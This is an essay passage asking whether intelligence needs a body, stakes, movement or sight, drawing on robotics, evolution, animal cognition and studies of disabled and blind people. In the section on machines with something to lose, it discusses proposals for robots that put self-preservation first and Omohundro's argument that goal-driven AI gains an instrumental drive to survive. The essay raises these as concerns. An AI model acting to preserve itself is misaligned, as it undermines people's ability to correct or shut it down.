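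The other reason is that designers choose what a learning program maximises, so the goal is never the program's own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. This brings back the stakes argument, partly by definition, because Roli and colleagues include setting and adjusting one's own goals among the abilities that define general intelligence. They add that even bacteria can choose goals in this sense, and that doing so doesn't imply consciousness.

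### Machines with something to lose

If stakes make a system more capable, engineers could try building them in. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed robots that would have to look after their own vulnerable bodies. They noted that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. They thought an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals. It would preserve itself through homeostasis, which means keeping its internal state within safe limits, as a body does with its temperature. They suggested using soft robotics to build such machines, and some soft electronic skins can already locate damage or repair themselves.

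Man and Damasio predicted that these machines would work better across a range of environments, have an equivalent of feelings and help researchers study consciousness. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected a robot able to sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it. The machines could work better even if they did not develop feelings.

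Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the idea with a small neural network instead of a robot. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and what it put at risk was its own learning rate, the number η in the training rule

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error).

If η is too low, the network learns slowly. If it is too high, each new example disrupts what the network learned from earlier ones.

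In the experiment, the digits 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it. Before doing either, it trained two simulated versions of itself on recent images, one with the changed rate and one with the current rate. It ingested the digit only if the version with the changed rate was more accurate. To make the task harder, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9.

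Without any swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With one swap every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A network whose rate changed at random became erratic. The pattern was the same with pictures of clothing. When periods with and without swaps alternated, the self-regulating network recovered quickly after the swaps began, but it tended to keep its high learning rate when they stopped, which may have reduced its accuracy.

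These results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but they don't show that vulnerability helps. The fixed-rate network kept the rate at which all the networks started, and it might have handled constant swaps much better with a higher one. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with standard methods of adjusting the rate, such as Adam. A fairer comparison would be a network that ran the same tests on itself but could raise or lower its rate freely, without depending on the digits. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the tests rather than from vulnerability.

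Misreading a digit may also have posed little risk to the network. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network guesses, not the true one, and the network tests that exact change before accepting it. If the program they ran works the same way, misreading a digit does not expose the network to an effect it hadn't tested.

### Skill without stakes

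Even if only living things can care about anything, a system may not need to care about a task to be good at it. Imagine that a mathematician becomes indestructible. She no longer needs food, and her body stays as it is without any effort. She might lose interest in mathematics, but there is no obvious reason she would lose the ability to prove theorems. An enactivist could say that she still benefits from what she learned while mortal. That would make mortality part of one way to acquire the ability, but there might be others.

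Training can supply a goal without any threat to the system's existence. In reinforcement learning, a program gets a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its survival does not appear in the formula, but it can still learn to play better than any person.

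The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation can also be the result of a goal rather than its source. A parcel-delivery robot can't work with a flat battery, so it has a reason to recharge even if nobody told it to survive. Man and colleagues ask what could possibly go wrong with robots designed for self-preservation, and mention a proposal to also give them enough feeling to have empathy. Omohundro's argument suggests that the same problems could arise in machines that nobody designed to preserve themselves.

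Froese and Ziemke would answer that a reward is still someone else's goal. They discuss a robot with two inputs labelled hunger and thirst, and say that only an observer gives these labels their meaning. But people did not choose their hunger either. Natural selection gave it to them, and they get many of their other goals from parents and teachers. Eating does keep a person alive, though, while winning at chess does nothing for the program. This difference affects who benefits from the goal, but it doesn't make the program's moves any worse.

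Running a business is a less tidy test than chess. Language models became much better at managing simulated vending machines between 2025 and 2026, although nothing happened to a model if its business failed. Since the later models had no more at stake than the early ones, a lack of stakes probably doesn't explain the early models' collapses.

Froese and Ziemke make a stronger practical case for self-production when they discuss robustness. An ordinary thermostat regulates a room's temperature but cannot repair itself, so it stops working if one of its parts breaks. An organism also maintains the parts that do its regulating. A machine that had to survive alone for centuries would need something similar, but one with a repair crew could do the same mathematics without it.

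## Does the order of evolution show that survival skills must come first?

In 1987 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that nearly all of evolutionary time had gone into developing perception and movement, and that AI researchers should start there too. He repeated the argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). The table lists some of his dates and scales the history of life to one calendar year.

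| Event | Years ago, according to Brooks | If life's history were one year |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 1 January |
| First photosynthetic plants | About 2.5 billion | 15 April |
| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million | 4 November |
| First mammals | 250 million | 5 December |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 5:45 p.m. on 31 December |
| Farming | 19,000 | Three minutes before midnight |
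| Writing | Less than 5,000 | Less than a minute before midnight |

By these dates, about 84% of life's history had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Brooks dates farming several thousand years too early, and some of his other dates are also wrong by current estimates, but correcting them would not change the pattern.

Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He based his research on a version of the strict reading that he called the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The system therefore needs sensors and motors, and typed input and output don't count as grounding.

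Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensing to action. In the lowest layer of his first robot, Allen, each sonar echo acted as a push away from the object, with a strength of 1/*d*² at distance *d*. A wall one metre to the left therefore pushed four times as hard as a wall two metres to the right, and the robot moved right. A second layer made Allen wander in a new random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places. Allen had no symbolic description of the room. Brooks thought the world was "its own best model", because a robot that looks again always gets up-to-date information.

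Hans Moravec gave a similar account of the mind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His observation that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move like a one-year-old is now known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes Moravec's explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Moravec thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, and that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because this older knowledge supports it. He believed that abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, seems difficult only because humans have not yet mastered it.

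Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took much the same view in the interview *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025). He said that if people understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "just a small veneer on the surface". The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that no squirrel can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so researchers should study what makes humans different. Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, and that people must learn it by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed but still considered imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

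Whether a squirrel is "almost all the way" depends on what one measures. Humans and squirrels probably last shared an ancestor 80 to 90 million years ago, when about 97% of the time from the first cells to humans had already passed, but a squirrel can't do any science.

People draw three conclusions from this timeline. One is that seeing and moving are hard, because they took so long to evolve. Another is that they are necessary for reasoning, because they came first. The third is that reasoning is easy, because it evolved late and quickly. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. If reasoning is easy, that counts against the idea that it requires seeing and moving.

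### What took three billion years?

For most of the time before the first vertebrates, all living things were single cells, without eyes or legs. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving cars, points out in an interview (Patel, 2025) that bacteria existed for two billion years without anything growing into an animal. If the time evolution took measured difficulty, the complex cell would be one of its hardest achievements, but that is no reason for AI researchers to start by building one. Brooks could reply that bacteria already sense food and swim towards it, but that would mean basic sensing and movement appeared early, and the long wait afterwards was for something other than those skills.

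The long wait for intelligent life may have had more to do with conditions on Earth than with the difficulty of any skill. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that the early Earth was unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and that humans arose relatively quickly once conditions were right. They argue against the physicist Brandon Carter's view that intelligent life normally takes so long to evolve that the planet's star burns out first, which would make Earth extremely lucky (Smithsonian Magazine, *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*).

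If Carter is right, the length of each stage is still little evidence of how hard it was. Suppose intelligence requires two steps in order, and each has a tiny constant chance per year, λ₁ for the first and λ₂ for the second. The probability that they happen in two particular years is about λ₁ × λ₂, whichever years those are. So among the few planets that complete both steps within the available time *T*, all pairs of dates in the right order are equally likely. The steps come on average at *T*/3 and 2*T*/3, even if one is much harder than the other.

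Making one step ten times harder makes success ten times rarer, but it doesn't change these averages. For example, one step might normally take 100 billion years and the other a trillion. Among planets with only six billion years available, those where both steps succeed still take about two billion years on average for each step. Anyone looking back at their own evolution is necessarily on a planet where both steps succeeded.

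Robotics offers better evidence that seeing and moving are hard. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalls that some of the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try. Later, larger programs on more powerful computers controlled a camera and a mechanical arm, but they could only sometimes find and grab a block on a table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, moved one metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move, so it took five hours to travel 20 metres.

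These skills were hard for machines at the time, but that could change. Arvind Narayanan notes that object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

### The genome is too small to store a brain

Moravec's idea that the brain encodes a billion years of experience cannot be literally true of what a baby inherits. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If storing the strength of each synapse takes one byte, storing them all takes 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store, so the genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, less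 than a hundred-thousandth of what is needed. Erdil gives a lower figure for the genome, 400 megabytes, which leads to the same conclusion.

The genome can therefore specify only such things as the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some instincts. Erdil compares evolution to the engineers who design a neural network and choose how to train it, and a person's learning during life to the training itself. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion seconds or so before the age of 30. Leading AI systems in 2024 already used at least as much computation and much more data, so he infers that brains must have better learning algorithms for the tasks at which they still beat machines.

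Erdil's calculation limits how much information evolution can pass on, but even a small genome can pass on a complicated skill. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a baby zebra that can run around and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not learn this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random. The zebra's genome probably contains rules for growing the right circuits, much as a short computer program can draw an intricate pattern by repeating one instruction.

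Erdil also revises Moravec's explanation of the paradox. He points out that communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange data much faster than people do. In his view, a skill becomes highly optimised only if it is old and if getting better at it greatly helps an animal survive and breed. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because communicating well is of little use to an animal while others communicate badly, and human reasoning is too recent to meet the first.

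This could also be why people misjudge which tasks are hard. After evolution has optimised a skill for a long time, nearly everyone is good at it, so it looks easy. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, whereas one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, partly for genetic reasons.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, novel writing, music and digital art. He also expected it to take over large parts of senior management without replacing the managers. He thought the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because it needs dexterity. He left teachers and pharmacists out of this later group because, although they work in person, they don't need especially fine perception or movement.

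Erdil's predictions about mathematics and software have held up well, but this doesn't show that a skill's evolutionary age is what matters. Models have a huge amount of mathematics and code to learn from, and computers can often check the answers, but there is no comparable record of the forces in a plumber's hands. Erdil's account also includes the supply of data, so his predictions could be right even if the evolutionary part is wrong.

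### Every ancestor had to eat

Natural selection can only work on animals that live long enough to breed. An early animal that could reason well but could not find food would have left no descendants. Survival skills therefore had to evolve first, whether or not reasoning depends on them.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. To update the odds that survival skills are necessary for reasoning, one multiplies them by

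P(survival skills came first, if they are necessary) / P(survival skills came first, if they are not).

Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds hardly change. Unlike an early animal, an AI system gets upkeep, so it can exist without being able to find its own energy.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, made a similar point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Moravec had argued for neural networks because animals have them, which McCarthy called a fallacy because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Neural networks have since become the most successful approach to AI, so Moravec's advice was good even though his argument was weak. Similarly, learning to move first could be a good way to build an intelligent machine without being the only way.

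Brooks discussed the objection that, since evolution sped up after symbols appeared, symbols may have been the key invention, and AI researchers might be able to skip the earlier stages. He answered that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That is a good reason not to control a robot with symbols alone. But the comparison covered only mobile robots, so it does not show that a machine has to move around in order to reason.

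### Octopuses and crows

Comparing separate lineages gives better evidence than tracing the history of one. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) argued that intelligence had evolved several times, always in animals that move. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind and not very intelligent, but octopuses and squid, which are also molluscs, are fast and have good eyes and large brains.

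He describes a film in which an octopus finds a small lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus tries to reach the lobster from various angles. Then it wraps three or four arms around the bowl and another around the cork, pulls the cork out and eats the lobster.

Birds are Moravec's other main example. He says crows have an intuitive sense of numbers up to seven, compared with three or four for humans. He also describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly reverse which response earns a reward. Most animals find this confusing, but primates and nearly all birds catch on after the first reversal.

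In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec also cites plants, sponges and clams as contrasting evidence, since they stay in place and show little sign of intelligence. A young sea squirt swims with the help of a simple brain, but it breaks down much of its nervous system when it settles on a rock and becomes an adult.

The intelligent species evolved only partly independently. Crows and humans both descend from an early reptile-like animal that already had eyes, legs and a vertebrate brain. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was much simpler, probably a small worm-like creature that lived around 600 million years ago. Hoffmann quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark about octopuses and their relatives that "evolution built minds twice over". An octopus's central brain forms a ring around its oesophagus, and Nautilus' *Another Path to Intelligence* describes a nervous system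 that extends through its body and into its arms. But the researcher Carl Shulman notes that even these very different nervous systems share an ancient origin.

Researchers also disagree about how many lineages are cognitively complex. *Multi trait convergent trends* starts from the premise that only vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses) and arthropods (such as insects) are. Some commentators objected that complex cognition or behaviour doesn't require a brain, and gave jellyfish and single cells as examples.

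Three lineages are not much evidence. If 80% of animal lineages move around, three lineages chosen at random would all be mobile about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Natural selection could also explain the pattern even if survival skills are not a prerequisite for intelligence. A clam has few decisions to make, so a large brain would use energy and bring little benefit. Selection would therefore tend to favor large brains in animals that move, but engineers can build a reasoning machine that never moves if they think it is worth the cost.

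Moravec drew cautious conclusions from these comparisons. In 1980 he suggested that the pressures on moving animals might mark "one route to the same goal for machines". By 1984 he thought mobile robots were the most likely route to solving some of the hardest problems in AI, such as common sense. Brooks credits him with the view that mobility and vision are a necessary basis for true intelligence, but these two essays support only the weaker claim that mobility is a practical route.

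No octopus or crow does science, so the human lineage is still the only one with full high-level intelligence. Shulman argues that animals like these were relatively easy to evolve from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm, which leaves three possibilities. Human intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, it may have required another very unlikely step, or the ancestor may have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend, without which humans would not be here to notice.

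In his interview with Karpathy, Patel mentions an idea from Shulman and the writer Gwern that birds may have a brain design that would work well at a larger size, but a bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly. Human ancestors had hands, so they could benefit more from extra intelligence by making and using tools. If this is right, the right kind of body helped intelligence evolve by making it more useful. But a developer who wants a more intelligent machine already has a reason to build one, whether or not it has hands.

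### If reasoning is the easy part

Brooks and Moravec both thought reasoning was easy, but in different senses. Brooks thought it was simple for a system that could already sense and move, so it should be hard for a machine without those abilities. Moravec thought it was not very difficult in itself, and cited as evidence that machines already reasoned better than they moved. If he was right, machines may reason well long before they move well. Moravec's paradox therefore poses a problem for the strict reading, although people often cite it to show how important bodies are, because it concerns machines that reasoned without bodies.

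Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. That could be true of human brains but not of machines, and he later wrote something close to this. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which humans have to calm by concentrating hard. He thought it was much easier to make the ripples in a shallow pan, as people do when they use an abacus instead of their memory.

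Sutton also makes an exception for mathematics. He says that finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. Patel said that all mammals can keep learning throughout their lives but almost none can do mathematics, while AI systems can do mathematics but can't keep learning. Sutton called this Moravec's paradox. The exception for mathematics is a large one because mathematics is an important part of high-level intelligence.

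A defender of the strict reading can object that playing checkers is not general intelligence, and Arvind Narayanan makes a related criticism. STRIPS, one of the programs that impressed Moravec, was written around 1970 to plan actions for a robot called Shakey. The robot could push a ramp against a platform, drive up it and push a block off the top, but its surroundings contained only clean walls and a few large, smooth objects. Narayanan says that programs of this kind fail outside closed domains with fixed rules, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which has been difficult to give machines. He suspects that a system may not be able to learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without everything that animal brains learned first.

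Language models now solve mathematical problems that the best human experts could not, so part of Narayanan's argument is out of date. He wrote that AI could not yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as scientific research, and that he regarded superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. The rules of proof are fixed, like the rules of chess, but finding a new proof can require ideas from anywhere in mathematics.

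His suggestion about what limits AI has held up better. He thought one obstacle might be the lack of quick, accurate feedback, since nobody can mark millions of legal arguments the way a computer can score millions of chess games. Computers can also check many proofs, so AI's rapid progress in mathematics fits this explanation.

These results count against the view that a system must move in order to reason well. But language models learned from human text, so Narayanan's suspicion could still be right under the inherited reading.

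Narayanan also argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox as a general rule, because AI researchers discuss only the tasks that interest them. Many other tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for computers. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers ignore the first two groups, the correlation becomes −1, and the paradox appears to be a general rule.

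This is a good reason not to forecast AI progress from the paradox alone. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the strict reading, even without a general rule.

Karpathy wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* in response to Sutton's interview. He agrees that animals don't learn by copying millions of documents. But he doubts that an AI system could learn everything from experience as Sutton wants, because the baby zebra gets its head start from evolution and researchers won't rerun evolution. He calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution" because it gives a model enough knowledge and ability to start learning by trial and error. He thinks the result is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect copy of humanity made from its documents.

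*The space of minds* (Karpathy, 2025) argues that animals and language models developed under different pressures. An animal may die if it fails at any essential task, so it has to be reasonably good at all of them. Developers train a language model to imitate text, earn rewards on particular tasks and please its users, so it can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier. Such a model could do advanced mathematics without first acquiring the abilities of a squirrel.

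Karpathy thinks developers might gradually make these ghosts more like animals, or the two might remain as different as planes and birds. Planes don't have feathers or flap their wings, but they need lift as birds do. Brooks thought no intelligent system could do without sensing and moving, which would make them like lift. Karpathy leaves open the possibility that they are more like feathers. Studying more birds wouldn't show which of the two flight requires, because every flying bird has both feathers and lift.

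## Do people need to move, see and find their way to become intelligent?

People are a better test than birds because they differ in which low-level skills they have. Some children never walk, some people are blind from birth, and some healthy adults get lost in their own homes. If high-level intelligence requires one of these skills, people who never had it should reason badly, so a single clear exception would refute the strict reading for that skill.

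To count as an exception, a person must have lacked the skill from early on. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, but doctors diagnosed his illness when he was 21, so he could have kept whatever he had learned by moving around as a child.

### Kittens on a carousel

In the best-known experiment on movement, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day on a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair walked in a circle and pulled the other round in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

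Held and Hein published the results in 1963. The walking kittens stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did not do these things reliably. A kitten therefore seems to need to move itself to learn to guide its body by sight. But the carried kittens caught up after two days of running around in a lit room, and the tests did not involve anything like reasoning.

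In 2000 the psychologist Joseph Campos and colleagues argued in *Travel Broadens the Mind* that crawling has wide effects on human babies. Babies who can crawl tend to be warier of heights than babies who can't, and better at finding hidden toys and following an adult's pointing. It is hard to tell whether crawling causes these differences, because babies who crawl early may have more mature brains.

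The experiment in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* avoids this problem. Researchers took a group of babies who could not yet crawl and randomly chose some to drive a motorized device. These babies became more sensitive than the others to visual signs of their own movement, and warier of heights. Because the motor moved them, controlling where they went seems to have mattered more than using their legs.

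Wariness of heights is itself a low-level skill, because it helps a baby avoid harm. There is less evidence that early movement improves reasoning. A series of experiments in the 1930s did not confirm that babies with advanced motor skills grow up to be more intelligent.

### Children who never walk

Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, provides a more direct test. It kills the nerve cells that drive the muscles, so the muscles waste away. Children with type 1 never sit without support, those with type 2 can sit but not walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk but may later lose the ability. If children need to explore on foot to become intelligent, those with type 3 should do best.

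*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of the disease. In the largest, from 2002, the child psychiatrist Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents when no drug for the disease existed. Their average IQ was 109.6 on Raven's matrices, a test in which a child picks the missing piece of a pattern. The population average is 100. They averaged 103.8 on a broader set of tests, and the verbal IQ score was 113.8.

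The review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* reports that von Gontard's team tested 18 children with type 1 of the disease, 58 with type 2 and 20 with type 3. The team found no difference in performance between the types. They also tested 45 healthy siblings and 59 healthy children from other families. Adolescents with the disease scored higher than healthy adolescents, perhaps because they had compensated for their physical limits by developing other abilities.

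The survivors may not have been typical, however. Of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with type 1. Some patients classified as type 1 bordered on type 2. The study is therefore much better evidence about children who can sit but not walk than about children who can hardly move.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) studied the more severe cases in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*. They reviewed the records of 22 untreated children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. None could sit unsupported or walk, and ten had never been able to hold up their heads. Seven breathed through a tube in the windpipe.

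Most intelligence tests require a child to speak, point or handle objects. In this study, the examiner pointed to the six possible answers to each Raven's puzzle in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary by moving the eyes or eyebrows. The median IQ was 120, and nobody scored below 100. One five-year-old girl had an IQ of 130 on the puzzles and scored 6 out of 64 on a scale of movement. Guessing would get about 6 of the 36 puzzles right, far too few for such an IQ.

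IQ had almost no correlation with movement (0.02) but a strong correlation with clarity of speech (0.83). With only 22 children, though, the true correlation between IQ and movement could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. All the children had severe disabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about the difference between moving a little and moving normally. The normal or high scores of children who could barely move are more informative.

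Zappa and colleagues had no control group, and they left out children who could not signal yes and no. Leaving out these children may have raised the average, but it cannot explain how the 22 children who took the test did so well. An examiner who knows the answers might also give them away through small cues, so a test whose examiner did not know them would be more convincing. Raven's puzzles measure only one kind of reasoning, but 13 of the children also took a grammar test, and their median score was the 50th percentile for their age.

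### Why do some treated children have delays?

Newer studies are less encouraging. Since 2016, drugs and gene therapy have allowed many more children with type 1 to survive, so researchers can now follow their development. Gnazzo and colleagues describe a group of 20, nearly all treated after symptoms had appeared. Eleven scored below 85 for cognition, including nine who scored 70 or less, and three scored above 115.

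In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 treated toddlers with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months. Fourteen scored below 85 on the cognitive part of a standard test for toddlers. About 16% of children in general score that low, which would be about five in a group of 32.

Gnazzo and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for the low scores. The disease results from a shortage of a protein that the brain also needs, and mice with too little of it produce fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Many tests also require movements that these children find difficult, which makes them look less able than they are. Finally, the children may learn less because they meet fewer other children, spend a lot of time in hospital and can't explore. Only the last explanation would support the idea that intelligence depends on movement,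 and even then the lack of company might matter more than the lack of movement.

Biagi and colleagues found that toddlers with better control of their hands had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but the link with overall movement was not statistically significant. We would expect this result if babies learn by handling things. But the cognitive test requires children to handle objects, so a toddler with weak hands could lose marks on a puzzle she understands. A shortage of the protein in the brain could also impair both hand control and thinking.

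Comparing the treated and untreated children gives a reason to doubt that immobility is the main cause. On the same 64-point movement scale, the treated toddlers had a median score of 51.5 when Biagi's team tested them. Zappa's more severely affected group had a median of 13, and the rest of Zappa's children had a median of 32. If poor movement caused low intelligence, Zappa's children should have done worse on intelligence tests, but none of them had a low IQ. The comparison is rough because the children differed in age, took different tests, and had survived under different conditions.

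Early treatment seems to help cognitive development. *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* reports average cognitive scores for six of seven children treated before they had symptoms, and a low-average score for the seventh. Results were more mixed among 11 children treated later. But early treatment both supplies the missing protein sooner and lets children move better, so these results can't show which of the two accounts for any benefit.

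*Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* found that older adults with weaker bodies did better on tests of abilities such as planning and attention. This may again be compensation, since people who can't play sports have more time to read. Other studies in Gnazzo's review found the opposite pattern or specific weaknesses in working memory, so the relationship is not settled.

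These studies show that a child can reason well without ever having sat up unaided, so intelligence does not strictly require walking or most other movement. The children could still move their eyes, and some could drive a wheelchair with a small joystick. The studies leave open whether being unable to move slows some children's thinking.

### What blind people know about elephants

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. A blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but believe that "yellow" is a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested how much people learn about appearance without sight, comparing 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education.

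Blind and sighted participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one aspect of appearance at a time. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put the two in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' figures was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the groups have in common, which is 66%, 59% and 12%.

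Most of the blind participants had probably never touched an elephant, but 15 of the 20 ranked it as bigger than a rhino. The obvious explanation is that sighted people had told them what animals look like, but the blind participants did better on shape than on colour, which is evidence against it. Sighted people described their colour piles in one or two words, such as "black and white", and needed long and inconsistent descriptions for shape, so people who learned from such descriptions should have done best on colour.

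Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If you know that an ostrich is a bird, you can infer that it has feathers and wings. This leads to characteristic mistakes. Half of the blind participants said that a hippo has fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but most blind participants chose the giraffe because it isn't a bird.

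Inference was more accurate than eyesight in one case. Most of the blind participants said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while three quarters of the sighted participants said sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Knowing what kind of animal something is doesn't help much in working out its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. That could explain why the groups disagreed. In a reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) offered another explanation, that sighted people's language is a poor guide to animals' colours. For example, people rarely mention that an elephant is grey. If this explanation is right, blind people may learn well from descriptions but rarely hear the ones they need.

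Bedny's group later asked whether blind people understand how colour works, even when they do not know particular colours. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) gives the example that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, who covered the study for the British Psychological Society, adds that blind people's inferences about objects new to them closely resembled sighted people's. Locke seems to have had it backwards, because blind people learned the principles of colour from conversation better than they learned individual facts about it.

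Sight is not necessary for high-level intelligence, even in the science of light. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became professor of mathematics at Cambridge, in the post that Isaac Newton had held, and he lectured on optics. People blind since infancy don't know what red looks like, but they lack an experience rather than a kind of reasoning.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that the brain areas that normally handle sight respond to language in people born blind, and that blind people may understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. These areas evolved for seeing, but they can apparently help with language even in people who have never seen anything.

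### Maps of places and maps of ideas

Navigation may be more closely connected to abstract thought than walking or sight is. Many neuroscientists think the brain organises ideas with the same system it uses to map places.

The system includes two kinds of neuron, which researchers first found in rats. A place cell, in the hippocampus, becomes active when the animal is at one particular spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, becomes active at many spots that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The animal can use both kinds of cell together to track where it is and how far it has moved, even in the dark.

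Researchers can rarely record single cells in people, so they look for a trace of the grid in brain scans. A pattern of equal triangles looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel goes through a full circle:

signal = *a* + *b* × cos(6(*θ* − *φ*)),

where *θ* is the direction of travel, *φ* is the orientation of the grid, *a* is the average signal and *b* is the strength of the effect. For example, if the grid is at 10 degrees, the signal should be high at 10, 70 and 130 degrees and low at 40 and 100. A pattern that repeats four or five times per circle would not count.

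In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens looked for this pattern in people who were not moving through any place. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes their experiment, in which participants watched drawings of a bird whose neck and legs changed in length. If neck length is treated as east–west position and leg length as north–south, each bird is a point on a map, and a bird whose neck and legs grow equally fast travels north-east. Some points had a Christmas symbol, and participants learned which bird went with which symbol. In the scanner they saw a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and chose the symbol they would reach.

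The signal varied in the sixfold pattern with the direction of change, although nobody had told the participants to think of the birds as a map. It appeared in the entorhinal cortex, where rats have grid cells, and in other areas, including the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

Later studies have had mixed results. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found the sixfold signal in the prefrontal cortex as people followed changes in emotion, in a space defined by pleasantness and intensity. The pattern was similar for faces and written phrases. But *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* found only incomplete evidence of the signal when people thought about others' social characteristics. The study of vowel sounds reported a pattern that was not sixfold.

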